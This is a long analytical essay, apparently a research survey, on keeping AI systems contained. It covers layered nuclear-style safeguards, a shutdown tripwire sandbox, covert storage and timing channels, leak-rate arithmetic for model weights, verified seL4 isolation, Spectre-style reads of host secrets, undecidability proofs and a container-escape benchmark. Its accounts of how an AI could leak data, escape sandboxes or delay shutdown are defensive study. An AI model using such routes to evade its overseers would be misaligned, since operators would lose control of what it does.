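The multiplication also assumes that every attempt starts from the beginning. If an agent that breaks the first layer can stay there and work on the second, it needs an average of 100 attempts per layer, or 300 in all. The figure of one in a million requires restoring the sandbox to a clean state after every attempt, or shutting it down as soon as one layer fails. All these failure rates are invented, but they indicate that a claim about layered security has to establish whether the layers share a cause of failure and what happens after the first one breaks.

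### Turchin's nuclear model

In the nuclear plants on which Turchin models confinement, the reactor's physical design prevents a runaway chain reaction, emergency rods stop the reaction if it starts to rise, a concrete building holds in radioactive material, and an exclusion zone protects people if the building fails. His four levels for AI follow the same order:

- **Safe design.** Developers build the system so that its goals and structure make dangerous behaviour unlikely, and so that it halts when something goes wrong.
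- **Active monitoring.** Circuit breakers stop the system if it tries to improve itself without permission or turns against its operators.
- **Isolation.** Sandboxes, restricted communication and physical barriers keep the system from acting on the outside world.
- **Measures outside.** If the system escapes, operators try to stop it remotely, for example with data designed to shut it down when it reads them.

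He expects the first two levels to provide most of the protection. If operators need the isolation level, he says, they have most likely failed already, and he gives it something like a 10% chance of stopping a malevolent AI. The monitoring level relies on a brief opportunity, since a system can't hide its plans before it has decided to hide them. A monitor that reads its reasoning might detect that decision.

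Turchin calculates that four independent layers, each with a 10% chance of failing, would all fail once in 10,000 times. He also considers about thirty weaker measures that each fail 90% of the time. If they are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9³⁰, or about 4.2%. But many of these measures depend on the same thing, such as being able to read the system's reasoning. If the thirty measures were really ten groups of three that always fail together, the chance that all of them fail would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

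He wants layers that work at different stages of an accident and by different mechanisms, and his nuclear examples show how hard this is to achieve. At Fukushima, he notes, the pools of spent fuel were inside the reactor building, so the meltdown affected them too. At Chernobyl, during an exercise that simulated an accident, the emergency rods briefly increased the reaction they were supposed to stop. Nothing was trying to defeat these safeguards, whereas an AI system might look for a dependency that its designers had overlooked.

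Since some risk always remains, Turchin would also ration use of the most capable systems. If each use has a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster altogether is about 90% over 1,000 uses and about 37% over 10,000. Rationing might suit an oracle that answers a few important questions, but not a coding agent that many people use all day. Turchin concedes that with millions of AIs running for many years, any containment system would eventually break.

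He lists other objections himself. The complete system might cost billions of dollars, and an AI that it isolated very well would be useful for little except abstract mathematics. Having the system might also encourage people to run more dangerous experiments. And some disasters would trip no alarm. In an example he borrows from the novelist Stanisław Lem, an AI changes the composition of toothpaste to lower human fertility and so solve ecological problems. The AI never rebels or escapes, because people carry out the plan for it.

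### A sandbox designed to be broken

Operators usually want every layer to hold, but *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes an inner layer that a dangerous system will break, and gives the system a reason to break it. The system's main goal is to be shut down. If it can't achieve that, it pursues its second goal, which is to do the work its operators want. Conitzer builds on earlier discussions of shutdown-seeking AI, including one by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson.

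The system runs inside two nested sandboxes. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any system capable enough to be worrying can get out of it. A simple, reliable button just outside the inner sandbox switches the system off. The outer sandbox is as strong as its builders can make it. A system of modest ability can't reach the button and keeps working, while a more capable one breaks out of the inner sandbox, presses the button and stops.

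The builders have to provide a way to trigger the shutdown for each dangerous ability. If they worry about unrestricted internet access, they can set up a public web page that triggers the shutdown when the system visits it. If they worry about manipulation, they can set puzzles about what other people are thinking. Solving these should be easier than manipulating the operators.

Conitzer's tripwire is an ingenious response to the regress of watchers. An ordinary tripwire has to detect a system that may be trying to avoid it, so its designers must anticipate how the system will hide. Conitzer's needs less vigilance because the system's goal is to set it off. But safety then depends on the system's goals, which containment was supposed to make less important. If training produces a system that tries to avoid being shut down, the inner sandbox gives no warning, and the operators must rely on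 the outer one.

Conitzer states what the design would need in an informal theorem. It says that people will never create a dangerous AI if, for every dangerous level of ability, there is a lower level at which four things are true:

1. Any system at or above the lower level can break the inner sandbox.
2. People test a system between the two levels before they try anything stronger.
3. That system breaks out immediately and presses the button.
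4. People then stop building stronger systems.

The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the conditions. Conitzer calls them strong and offers them mainly to show how hard it is to make such a design foolproof. The first condition requires the builders to foresee every dangerous ability, and the second fails if ability jumps suddenly from one system to the next.

The third condition is doubtful for current language models, because an instruction is only one influence on what they do. Conitzer gives the example of a model that has also learned to complete every objective it receives. Such a model might postpone its shutdown until it had finished the work, and make major changes in the world along the way. Even a system that wanted to stop might do so destructively, or first create other systems to make sure it stayed off.

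The outer sandbox also needs an opening through which the system can do useful work, so it has the observer problem too. If the system can manipulate people through that opening but can't solve the puzzles, the builders have made the inner sandbox too strong. Conitzer suggests that a system able to manipulate people could surely get someone to visit the web page, but he admits that builders may misjudge this.

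Two of his objections concern ordinary use. The system may waste its time trying to reach the button, although he thinks developers could get it to give up soon and turn to its task. It may also work well for years, until people depend on it, and then find a way to switch itself off. He therefore prefers puzzles that a system either solves at once or never solves.

The fourth condition depends entirely on people. A company whose system keeps shutting itself down has a product that doesn't work, and the easiest fix is to make the inner sandbox a little stronger and switch the system back on. Conitzer fears that developers would do this repeatedly, each time accepting a more capable system, until a system had a dangerous ability that nobody anticipated.

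## What security theory says about leaks through shared resources

Computer scientists studied a version of the containment problem long before there were AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who wants to use someone else's program. If the program calculates taxes, for example, the customer has to give it her income figures, and its owner may have written it to send those figures to him.

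Lampson assumed that the customer could stop the program from reading or changing any data she had not given it. The program could still harm her by doing its job badly or by leaking the data she had given it. Bad work shows up as wrong answers, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. He wanted a method that would work for any program, and he accepted that some programs would stop working once confined.

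A company that gives its code to an AI agent is in much the same position as this customer. Lampson had a dishonest owner in mind, but his analysis doesn't depend on who wants the information leaked, or why.

### Three kinds of channel

Lampson collected examples of possible leaks and sorted them into three groups:

- **Storage channels.** The confined program writes something that another program can read, then or later. It might leave a file in its owner's directory.
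- **Legitimate channels.** The program has to produce some output that its owner will see, such as a bill, and the amount charged can encode the customer's data. A standard form of bill can cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but not to zero.
- **Covert channels.** The program signals through something that nobody intended to carry information, such as its effect on how fast the machine runs.

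Security engineers have since come to use "covert channel" for storage as well as timing when either carries information that the rules forbid.

Suppose programs A and B aren't allowed to communicate, but they share a disk, and A holds a secret. If B can read how much space is free, A can signal the secret by saving or deleting files, which makes the disk a storage channel. If B can't read the free space, it may still be able to measure how much longer its requests take when A keeps the disk busy, which makes the disk a timing channel.

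In both cases A does only what it has permission to do, and the disk works as its designers intended. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes such a channel as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. Engineers therefore can't remove it as they would an ordinary bug. They have to stop the programs from sharing the resource or change how the programs share it.

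A covert channel also needs a receiver who knows what to look for. The owner of the tax program can choose a code in advance and read the leaked data himself, but a single AI agent has no obvious receiver. Other copies of the same model running on the same machines might fill that role. Agents may not need a covert channel, since OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages in July 2026 on a board that nobody had approved.

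### Lampson's remedies

The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the confined program never calls any other program. Lampson dismissed this as impractical, because a program needs the operating system to read a file, and even the automatic sharing of processor time can leak. He proposed a weaker rule that lets a confined program call other programs if the customer trusts them or if they are confined too.

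This rule makes the operating system part of the trusted computing base, so the operating system must block every channel it creates. Lampson thought the number of channels was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite". He doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify them all in even a moderately complex system.

For bills and timing he suggested masking, which means the customer determines what goes into the channel. She can work out the bill from a published price list and send it with the job, and the owner can refuse the job if he disagrees. Companies already buy goods this way with purchase orders. If the bill depends only on what the customer specified, the program can't hide anything in it. For timing, the operating system would make the program's visible use of the machine match her specification by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk requests.

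Lampson expected this to require a lot of resources. For customers who could tolerate some leakage, he suggested limiting how much information the channel could carry, which would require fewer.

According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner agreed in a reply published in 1975 that closing the covert channels would impose an "unreasonable performance penalty", though he thought operators could close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead. One idea was to give each program a virtual clock that advances only with the program's own work, so that it can't tell when another program has slowed it down. But users also have a sense of time from outside the system. So does an agent with internet access, because every reply from an outside service gives it a hint of how much time has passed.

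### Non-interference

Lampson's method relied on somebody thinking of each channel. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined security without mentioning channels. They treated a computer system as a machine that starts in a fixed state, accepts commands from its users and shows each user some output.

Call the users who hold the secret H, for high, and the users who must not learn it L, for low. Take any sequence of commands *w*, delete all of H's commands from it, and run what is left from the same starting state. H does not interfere with L if L sees the same output both times:

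see(L, *w*) = see(L, *w* without H's commands), for every sequence *w*.

The shared disk does not meet this definition. Suppose it holds 100 gigabytes, H saves a 10-gigabyte file, and L then asks how much space is free. L sees 90. Without H's command L would have seen 100, so H has interfered. If the operator gives each side a fixed half of the disk, L sees 50 in both runs. That removes the interference in this sequence of commands, but the definition covers every possible sequence. For a system that accepts endless commands, no finite set of tests can show that the definition is met, so somebody has to prove it.

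The condition restricts influence in only one direction. An operator (L) can send any number of questions and files to a confined agent (H) without violating it, but the agent can't send back an answer. If the agent prints "yes" and the operator reads it, deleting the agent's commands leaves a blank screen, so the two runs differ. Any output that depends on what the agent did therefore breaks non-interference between the agent and its reader. This makes the first steps of Chalmers's argument precise without assuming anything about intelligence.

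Security theorists responded by proposing policies that name the routes information may take and forbid the rest, instead of forbidding every flow. Goguen and Meseguer gave such a rule for two groups of users who may communicate only through a chosen set of commands. Deleting all the commands that one group issues outside that set must not change what the other group sees.

A company could use a policy of this kind to send everything a coding agent writes through a reviewer. Information may go from the agent to the reviewer and from the reviewer to the outside world, but not directly from the agent to the outside. Theorists call such a policy intransitive, because permission for the two steps doesn't imply permission for the direct route. Goguen and Meseguer allowed for these policies, but Reid (2019), in *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*, regards a 1992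 report by John Rushby as the accepted extension of their definition to intransitive policies. In the extended version, we delete one of the agent's actions only if no later chain of permitted steps could have carried information about it outside.

A proof of this kind can guarantee that nothing bypasses the reviewer, but the reviewer still has to judge what the agent hands over. Goguen and Meseguer also set aside the problem of readers inferring forbidden facts from permitted ones.

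### How much a leak can carry

The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably, measured in bits per second. An operator may try to reduce it by adding noise, for example by making the disk respond at irregular speeds. Lampson pointed out that noise doesn't close a channel, because a sender who has any effect on the system, however small, can encode a message so that it gets through.

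A standard formula from information theory shows how quickly the capacity falls. Suppose a sender makes *n* signals a second, each standing for 0 or 1, and the receiver misreads each one with probability *p*. If the errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, the capacity is

*C* = *n* × [1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)].

At ten signals a second and a 10% error rate, the channel can carry about 5.3 bits per second. If the operator raises the error rate to 40%, the capacity falls to about 0.29 bits per second. It reaches zero only at 50%, when the received signals are no more accurate than random guesses.

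The US Department of Defense's 1985 evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book, cover how much leakage to accept in computers that hold classified information. The chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* treats a rate above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it would be odd to call a system secure if secrets could leave it as fast as ordinary output. The chapter accepts channels below one bit per second in most settings, since removing them could be expensive and slow the machine for everybody. It also recommends that, where possible, operators be able to audit the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

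These thresholds reflect the equipment of the time and the cost of doing better. How much of a secret can leak within them depends on its size. The following table compares the thresholds with a fairly ordinary network connection, using a 256-bit secret key, a common length in encryption, and a one-terabyte file, a plausible size for the weights of a large AI model. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model with suitable hardware and software.

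| Capacity in bits per second | Data sent in 30 days | Time to send a 256-bit key | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32.4 kilobytes | 43 minutes | 2.5 million years |
| 1 | 324 kilobytes | 4 minutes | 250,000 years |
| 100 | 32.4 megabytes | 2.6 seconds | 2,500 years |
| 100 million | 32.4 terabytes | Almost at once | 22 hours |

At one bit per second, the channel sends 2,592,000 bits in 30 days, which is 324,000 characters of plain text, or about the length of a short book. Sending the terabyte would take about 250,000 years. A limit of one bit per second therefore stops somebody from copying the weights through that channel, but it does almost nothing to stop a password, an encryption key or a message to an accomplice from getting out.

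The limit also has to cover all the channels together, including ordinary output. If a million sandboxes each leaked one bit per second, and each sent a different part of the file, they could move a terabyte in about three months. If the coding agent delivered its 3,000 lines, or 960,000 bits, every day, it would take more than 22,000 years to send a terabyte, but a million such agents would take just over eight days. An operator with many customers therefore can't rely on a low cap on total output, and would have to consider how much any one recipient or group of recipients could collect. It would have to apply the limit around the computers that run the model, since the sandbox usually encloses only the commands.

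*How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered* (2022) applies similar accounting to the study of a dangerous AI system. It proposes comparing the scientific value of each bit researchers receive with the risk that the bit helps the system manipulate them. An automated test that reports a whole-number percentage gives them fewer than seven bits, while a team that reads all the system's output may take in millions. The essay recommends starting with the tests that are most informative per bit. It also concludes that adding a researcher, or a tool for inspecting the system's internal workings, can sometimes make an experiment more dangerous.

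The essay concedes that counting bits is imperfect, because people judge a message better when they have time to think about it. Capacity also doesn't measure what the bits mean, so a twenty-bit message can still specify a toxic drug.

### What the seL4 proof establishes

In the 2013 paper *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a form of intransitive non-interference for a real operating-system kernel. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does as little as possible and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. It can divide a machine into partitions, each with its own memory and its own turn on the processor. An operator can run a full copy of Linux inside a partition, so confined software can keep its usual environment.

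Murray and colleagues used a threat model that suits a suspicious operator. They assumed that, once the system has started, all the software in the partitions is malicious, works together, knows the system's complete code and configuration, and may attempt any kernel call. Under the theorem, this software still can't use the kernel's storage to pass information between partitions, except where the policy allows it.

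The proof covers all 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code, but indirectly. An earlier project, which took about 25 person-years, had already proved that the code does only what an abstract specification of the kernel allows. Murray and colleagues proved that the specification was secure, and the earlier result extended this to the code.

A kernel can leak a secret even when it follows its specification. A specification often leaves a choice open, for instance by allowing the kernel to return either of two results. If the code chooses between them based on another partition's secret, the result reveals the secret. The team therefore had to rewrite the specification until no such open choice was visible to a user. This took about 23 person-months, nearly as much work as the security proof itself.

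The work uncovered leaks that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel removes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so the effect of one partition deleting its reference depends on whether another partition still has one. The team dealt with this by requiring the system to start with spare references that nobody can delete. For storage inside one small kernel, the work came close to the rigorous search that Lampson doubted was possible.

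The guarantee holds only under certain conditions. The 2013 proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and about 450 lines of low-level assembly code were correct, and that no device could read or write memory without going through the processor. It applied to a machine with one processor, and the operator had to turn off most interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor to respond.

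The proof did not cover timing. Its mathematical model included the order of events and the regular ticks of a clock, but not how long each operation takes on real hardware. Murray and colleagues named several timing channels that certainly existed in seL4, including shared caches, the small, fast memories where a processor keeps recently used data. They doubted that anyone could eliminate such channels on ordinary modern hardware, and expected operators to reduce the channels' capacity instead.

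The seL4 Foundation, which oversees the project, is equally frank in *What the Proofs Assume*. The foundation explains that the confidentiality proof assumes a hardware model that captures every relevant channel, then adds, "We know this not to be the case." The theorem remains valid, but it covers only the channels in the model.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two kinds of processor flaw that made this gap look much more serious. Both arise from speculative execution, a technique modern processors use to save time. The processor guesses which instruction comes next, or whether a program may read a piece of memory, and carries on without waiting for confirmation. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results.

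The discarded work can leave traces in the cache. A program can't read those traces directly, but it can time the processor's responses and infer what data the processor had accessed. On many machines, Meltdown let an ordinary program recover data from the kernel's memory. Spectre made a correctly written program leak its own data through the same kind of trace.

Engineers had known about timing channels through caches for years, and had often treated them as a way for two cooperating programs to communicate, or for one program to learn a little about another's behaviour. The 2018 disclosures showed that an attacker could recover the contents of protected memory without the victim's cooperation, even if the software had no bugs and the processor got every calculation right.

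In Lampson's example, a confined program tries to send out a secret it holds. Spectre or Meltdown may instead let a confined program read secrets from outside its sandbox. If an AI system recovered one of the host's passwords this way, it could use the password to escape.

The seL4 theorem had excluded timing from the start, so the disclosures did not refute it, but they made that exclusion harder to treat as minor. A proof about software can't cover behaviour that the hardware model leaves out. Processor makers and software companies issued repairs, some of which slowed machines down, and researchers went on to find related flaws.

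### Verified isolation in 2026

The most direct response is time protection, which aims to stop programs from learning about each other through timing, much as memory protection stops them from reading each other's data. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains the method. The operating system divides the larger caches so that each program has its own part. When it switches from one program to another, it resets the smaller caches and other hidden state inside the processor to fixed contents. It then waits until a fixed time has passed, a modern form of Lampson's masking, so that the length of the switch reveals nothing.

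Even a one-way connection is hard to build on shared hardware. Suppose a sender can write to a page of memory that a receiver can only read. Reading the page changes what is in the cache, so the sender's next access may take more or less time. From that difference the sender can tell that the receiver has read the page, so information has flowed backwards without the receiver writing anything. Sison concludes that the operating system needs a way to clear just the shared page from the divided cache.

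Researchers have built time protection into seL4 and tested it on several kinds of processor. They were still proving that it works in September 2026, according to Sison's *Where are we with time protection*. A new approach had removed the main reason this work kept breaking seL4's existing proofs. Sison's group had also built one-way communication meant to be free of backward timing channels, but had not yet verified it.

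The proofs about storage have advanced further. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the confidentiality proof now covers 64-bit Arm processors. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports that, for two other processor types, researchers have also shown that the compiler translated the kernel correctly, so users of those processors no longer have to trust the compiler. The company Neutrality is building a cloud hosting platform on seL4, with a mathematical proof that customers' workloads are isolated from each other.

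*Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) lists remaining gaps in seL4's verification, including unverified start-up code, a simplified treatment of caches, and unfinished verification for multicore processors. Servers that run AI agents normally have many cores. They may also use graphics processors, which usually read and write memory directly. According to the seL4 Foundation, the kernel's guarantees carry over to systems with such devices only if developers verify the drivers. Most agents today work in containers and virtual machines, which run on much larger kernels and hypervisors that have no comparable proof.

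Flaws also turn up in the parts of seL4 that the proofs don't cover. Its developers audited those parts for release 17.0.0 and fixed a number of problems, some of which could have affected security. The seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting several of them. The auditors knew where to look because any flaws were likely to be in the unproven code.

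## What computability theory proves about containment, and what it does not

The seL4 proofs took years of work on one small kernel. It would be more useful to have a tool that could examine any program and report whether running it would harm anybody, so that an operator could run only the programs it cleared. Computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a computer can answer, proves that nobody can build such a tool. Several writers infer that nobody can contain a superintelligent AI either, which is a much stronger claim.

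### The halting problem

Some programs finish, or halt, and others run forever. The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input and correctly reports which will happen. Running the program isn't enough, because a program that is still going after a year may stop a second later. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. If it did, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code, then loops forever if the prediction is "halts" and halts if the prediction is "loops". The procedure's prediction about this program would be wrong either way. Mathematicians call a yes-or-no question undecidable when no procedure finishes with the right answer in every case.

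### From halting to harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied Turing's result to AI. They describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise.

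They divide this task between two procedures. Harm(R, D) reports whether running R on D would harm people. Control(R, D) consults Harm, disables the program if the answer is yes, and lets it run if the answer is no. Their proof that Harm cannot exist goes as follows:

1. Assume that Harm exists, always finishes and is always right.
2. Take any program T and any input I, without knowing whether T halts on I.
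3. Write a program called HaltHarm with two lines. The first line runs T on I. The second runs HarmHumans, a program that harms people and takes a finite time to do it.
4. HaltHarm reaches its second line only if T halts. T can't hurt anyone while it runs, because a Turing machine, the abstract computer that such proofs describe, is "isolated from the external world". HaltHarm therefore harms people if T halts, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
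5. Ask Harm about HaltHarm, with T and I as the input. If the answer is yes, T halts. If it is no, T runs forever.
6. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm does not exist.

So far the theorem is about arbitrary programs. To apply it to containment, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can carry out any program it receives. They also assume that the state of the world can include any input to such a machine, and that the superintelligence has at least one harmful operation available. R can then do whatever HaltHarm does, so no procedure can tell for every D whether R will harm people. Control would have to solve the same problem as Harm, because if it blocked exactly the harmful runs, anyone could learn which runs were harmful by seeing what it blocked.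 Alfonseca and colleagues therefore conclude that the containment problem is incomputable.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues first presented the proof in a 2016 preprint, where they claimed that containment is impossible in principle. In the 2021 version, they claim this only of "total containment", and they concede that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily low, though not zero. A low error rate is less reassuring than it seems if it is an average over many programs, because an operator may face a program that somebody designed to be an exception.

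The later version also changed the question that leads into the proof. The new question is whether experts could test a superintelligence that is already perfectly contained and verify that it is safe to release. The theorem applies directly to that question, which is separate from whether the container holds during the tests.

### Rice's theorem

The same proof would work for properties other than harm. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that every non-trivial property of what programs compute is undecidable, where "non-trivial" means some programs have the property and others lack it. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) says that the halting problem "contaminates many, many other problems". For example, no procedure can tell for every program whether it accepts exactly one password.

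The standard proof, which Gumbau Mezquita reproduces, uses the same construction as HaltHarm. Suppose that a program Q has the property and that a program that never produces output lacks it. (If the silent program has the property, Q is chosen to lack it instead.) A new program first runs T on I and then does whatever Q does. If T halts, the new program behaves like Q and has the property. If T runs forever, the new program never produces output and lacks the property. A test for the property would therefore determine whether T halts on I.

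*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, traces the core of the argument to Rice's theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues also use the theorem to argue that no procedure can tell in general whether a program is superintelligent, so we may not know when a superintelligence has arrived.

Rice's theorem covers only which outputs a program gives for which inputs, but harm also depends on what the computer is connected to. A program that prints "open the valve" is harmless if its output goes only to a screen, but could kill someone if its output controls a chemical plant. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) formalizes traits such as being contained or moral, and shows that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether anyone can decide if a machine has such a trait. This leaves the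 question open, so it is not evidence that a test for containment exists.

Fox also argues that intelligent machines obey the laws of physics and so, as far as anyone knows, can't compute anything that a Turing machine can't. If he is right, a superintelligence couldn't inspect other programs perfectly either.

### A robot that consults its inspector

*Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) examines whether an observer who can read a robot's program and watch it work can always tell if the robot will obey a given set of rules. Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly, because the paper's robots repeat a cycle of sensing, planning and acting, and each cycle must produce an action in finite time. HaltHarm would not qualify as a robot program, since it could get stuck on its first line.

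Their first proof avoids this problem by spreading the computation over many cycles. In each cycle, the robot obeys the rules and runs 100 steps of T. If T ever halts, the robot starts breaking the rules. A method that could tell whether any given robot will always obey would therefore solve the halting problem. This proof requires robots with unlimited memory, because T may need more and more of it.

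The second proof allows robots with limited memory and doesn't use the halting problem. Suppose a module always correctly reports whether the instruction one robot is about to send another is ethical, and is small enough for a robot to run. A programmer installs it in a robot that can send either an ethical or an unethical instruction in a certain situation. When this robot meets another with the same program in that situation, it runs the module on its own next action. The robot then sends the unethical instruction if the module reports "ethical" and the ethical one if it reports "unethical", so the module is wrong in both cases.

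Limiting how long the robot may run doesn't defeat this argument, because the exchange is short. But the argument assumes that the robot can run or query the module, and that the module always answers yes or no. Operators can avoid both conditions by keeping a checker outside the sandbox and letting it answer "don't know". A system without access to the checker can't reliably do the opposite of what the checker reports, though a capable one might guess the answer. The theorem is a good reason to keep monitors out of reach of the systems they watch.

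### Every program, or this one

These theorems rule out a procedure that works for every program. Alfonseca and colleagues say that no procedure can predict for every program whether it will halt, but people can predict it for some. CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem has a proof.

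Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show that even tiny programs can be hard to analyse. A busy beaver is the Turing machine that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before halting, among all machines with the same number of internal states. The five-state champion, found in 1989, writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. At the time of their paper, about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed the 1989 champion as the winner. The general problem is still undecidable. As Alfonseca and colleagues explain, there is an answer for each particular number of states, but the procedures needed to find it grow more complex without limit as the number of states increases.

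One possible reply is that a superintelligence differs from other particular programs because it can run all of them. A program that can run anything is as hard to predict as everything it might run. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary programs, and that the problems people want solved don't require one that does. This answer doesn't fit today's coding agents well, since most of their job is writing and running new programs.

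A time limit is a better answer for such agents. If the sandbox stops every program after a million steps, a tester can check whether T halts within the limit by running it for that many steps on an isolated machine. The test has to use the same inputs as the real run, so it is much less informative about a program that will receive live data from the internet.

Limiting memory also makes halting decidable in principle. A machine with finite memory and no outside input must eventually halt or return to an earlier state, and if it returns to one, it loops forever. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, so the slowest cases would take far too long to check in practice.

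The theorems rule out an inspector that always reaches the right answer, but not one that clears a program only when it has a proof of safety and rejects everything else, including some harmless programs. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes an arrangement of this kind called proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that the recipient's computer checks before running the program.

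*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) likewise recommends building guarantees into a model's architecture instead of testing an arbitrary model afterwards. One of these guarantees is that the model always halts, so a tester could run it to the end on any given input and examine the result. But halting doesn't make the result safe, since if T halts, HaltHarm harms people and then halts too.

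### Blocking without predicting

Two other writers extend the impossibility claims beyond the theorems. In *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2023) defines monitoring as observing and predicting a system well enough to intervene before it does harm. He argues that nobody can reliably foresee some capabilities of advanced systems, because the systems are complex and human understanding is limited. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider defines complete control as predicting everything a system will do and ensuring it meets safety requirements in every scenario. Haider lists five obstacles, including the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues, and recommends managing risk instead of pursuing perfect containment.

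Both definitions require predicting what a program will do, but a sandbox can limit a program without predicting its behavior, as a gate that blocks long messages does.

Suppose HarmHumans works by sending a network command that opens a valve at a chemical plant. An operator runs HaltHarm on a machine whose kernel blocks every attempt to send data over a network. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never tries to send the command, and if T halts, the kernel blocks the attempt. The valve stays shut either way, so the operator doesn't need to find out whether T halts. The impossibility proof's assumption that T can't hurt anyone while it runs relies on the same kind of isolation.

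This sandbox doesn't contain HaltHarm as Alfonseca and colleagues define containment, because it would also block harmless packets. They prove that no control can stop all harmful programs while letting all harmless ones act. A control that also stops harmless actions can still prevent a particular kind of harm. Their objection that complete isolation would give up the benefits of a superintelligence has nothing to do with computability.

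Schneider proved that a monitor that can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties. These are rules of the form "this never happens". His analysis covers firewalls and most of the protection in operating systems. Basin et al. (2012) restate the result as two conditions. The sequence of actions in a run must be enough to show whether the run obeys the rule, and a run that obeys the rule must obey it at every point along the way.

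His simplest example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and starts in the first. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the second state, where it stops the program if it tries to send a message and permits everything else. The monitor needs only one bit of memory, however complicated the program is, and it doesn't analyse the program's code.

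A monitor of this kind can't enforce some other rules:

- **A customer who pays must eventually receive the service.** However long the customer has waited, the service could still arrive, so there is never a moment when the monitor can say that the program has broken the rule. Stopping the program would only ensure that the service never comes.
- **No information may flow from a secret to an outsider.** As with non-interference, this depends on what the outsider would have seen in other possible runs, and the monitor sees only one. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding all messages.
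- **Nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a resource.** This is a safety property, but the monitor can't stop the clock. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program.

The monitor must also see every relevant step, and the program must not be able to alter the monitor. Both conditions depend on the trusted computing base.

### One program under two rules

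Schneider's result helps an operator only if the monitor can recognise the forbidden act. Suppose the billing agent writes a program that reads the customer records, saves this month's invoices to a file and sends a copy of the records to an outside address. The table below compares two rules for this program.

| Step | "No packet leaves" | "No harm is done" |
|---|---|---|
| Read the customer records | Allowed | Depends on what the program does with them later |
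| Save the invoices to a file | Allowed | Depends on whether the amounts are right and who has to pay them |
| Send the records to an outside address | Stopped | Depends on who owns the address and what they do with the records |

The monitor can apply the first rule by checking what kind of request the program is making. It stops the third step even if the address belongs to the company's own backup service, so it may block something harmless. It allows the second step even if the program has added 10% to every bill.

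To enforce the second rule, the monitor would have to tell a correct invoice from an inflated one, although the request to save the file looks the same in both cases. Schneider requires the monitor to have a computable test that gives an answer at every step. "Is this a request to send?" can be such a test, but nobody has one for harm. The harm may also come weeks later, when a customer pays the inflated bill and can't afford the rent. By then the program has finished, so the monitor can't prevent the harm.

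Even the first rule must be defined carefully. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the definition of sending must include them all. Covert channels can carry information without packets, so information can still leak even if an operator perfectly enforces "no packet leaves".

The undecidability result matters again when the agent's product is a program. Suppose the agent saves HaltHarm to a file and doesn't try to send anything. The sandbox has enforced its rule, but the company still has to decide whether to run the file on a machine with a network connection. No procedure can make that decision correctly for every file an agent might produce. The company could require a proof of safety with each file, but it would then have to reject most of the code agents write today.

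## Experiments in which models try to break out of containers and virtual machines

No theorem settles whether a given model can escape a given sandbox, so researchers test this by telling models to escape. In March 2026 the University of Oxford and AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, a public set of 18 such tests. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) explains how the tests work.

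The model gets a command line inside a Linux container and is told to read a protected text file on the host. The file holds a secret string that the model shouldn't be able to reach from inside the container, so submitting the exact string counts as proof of escape. The host is itself a virtual machine, which adds a second layer of containment.

The model is told that it is in a container and must escape, but it has to find the weakness itself. Nobody monitors it or tries to stop it. The tests don't cover attacks on the hypervisor, leaks through the hardware or attempts to persuade the operators.

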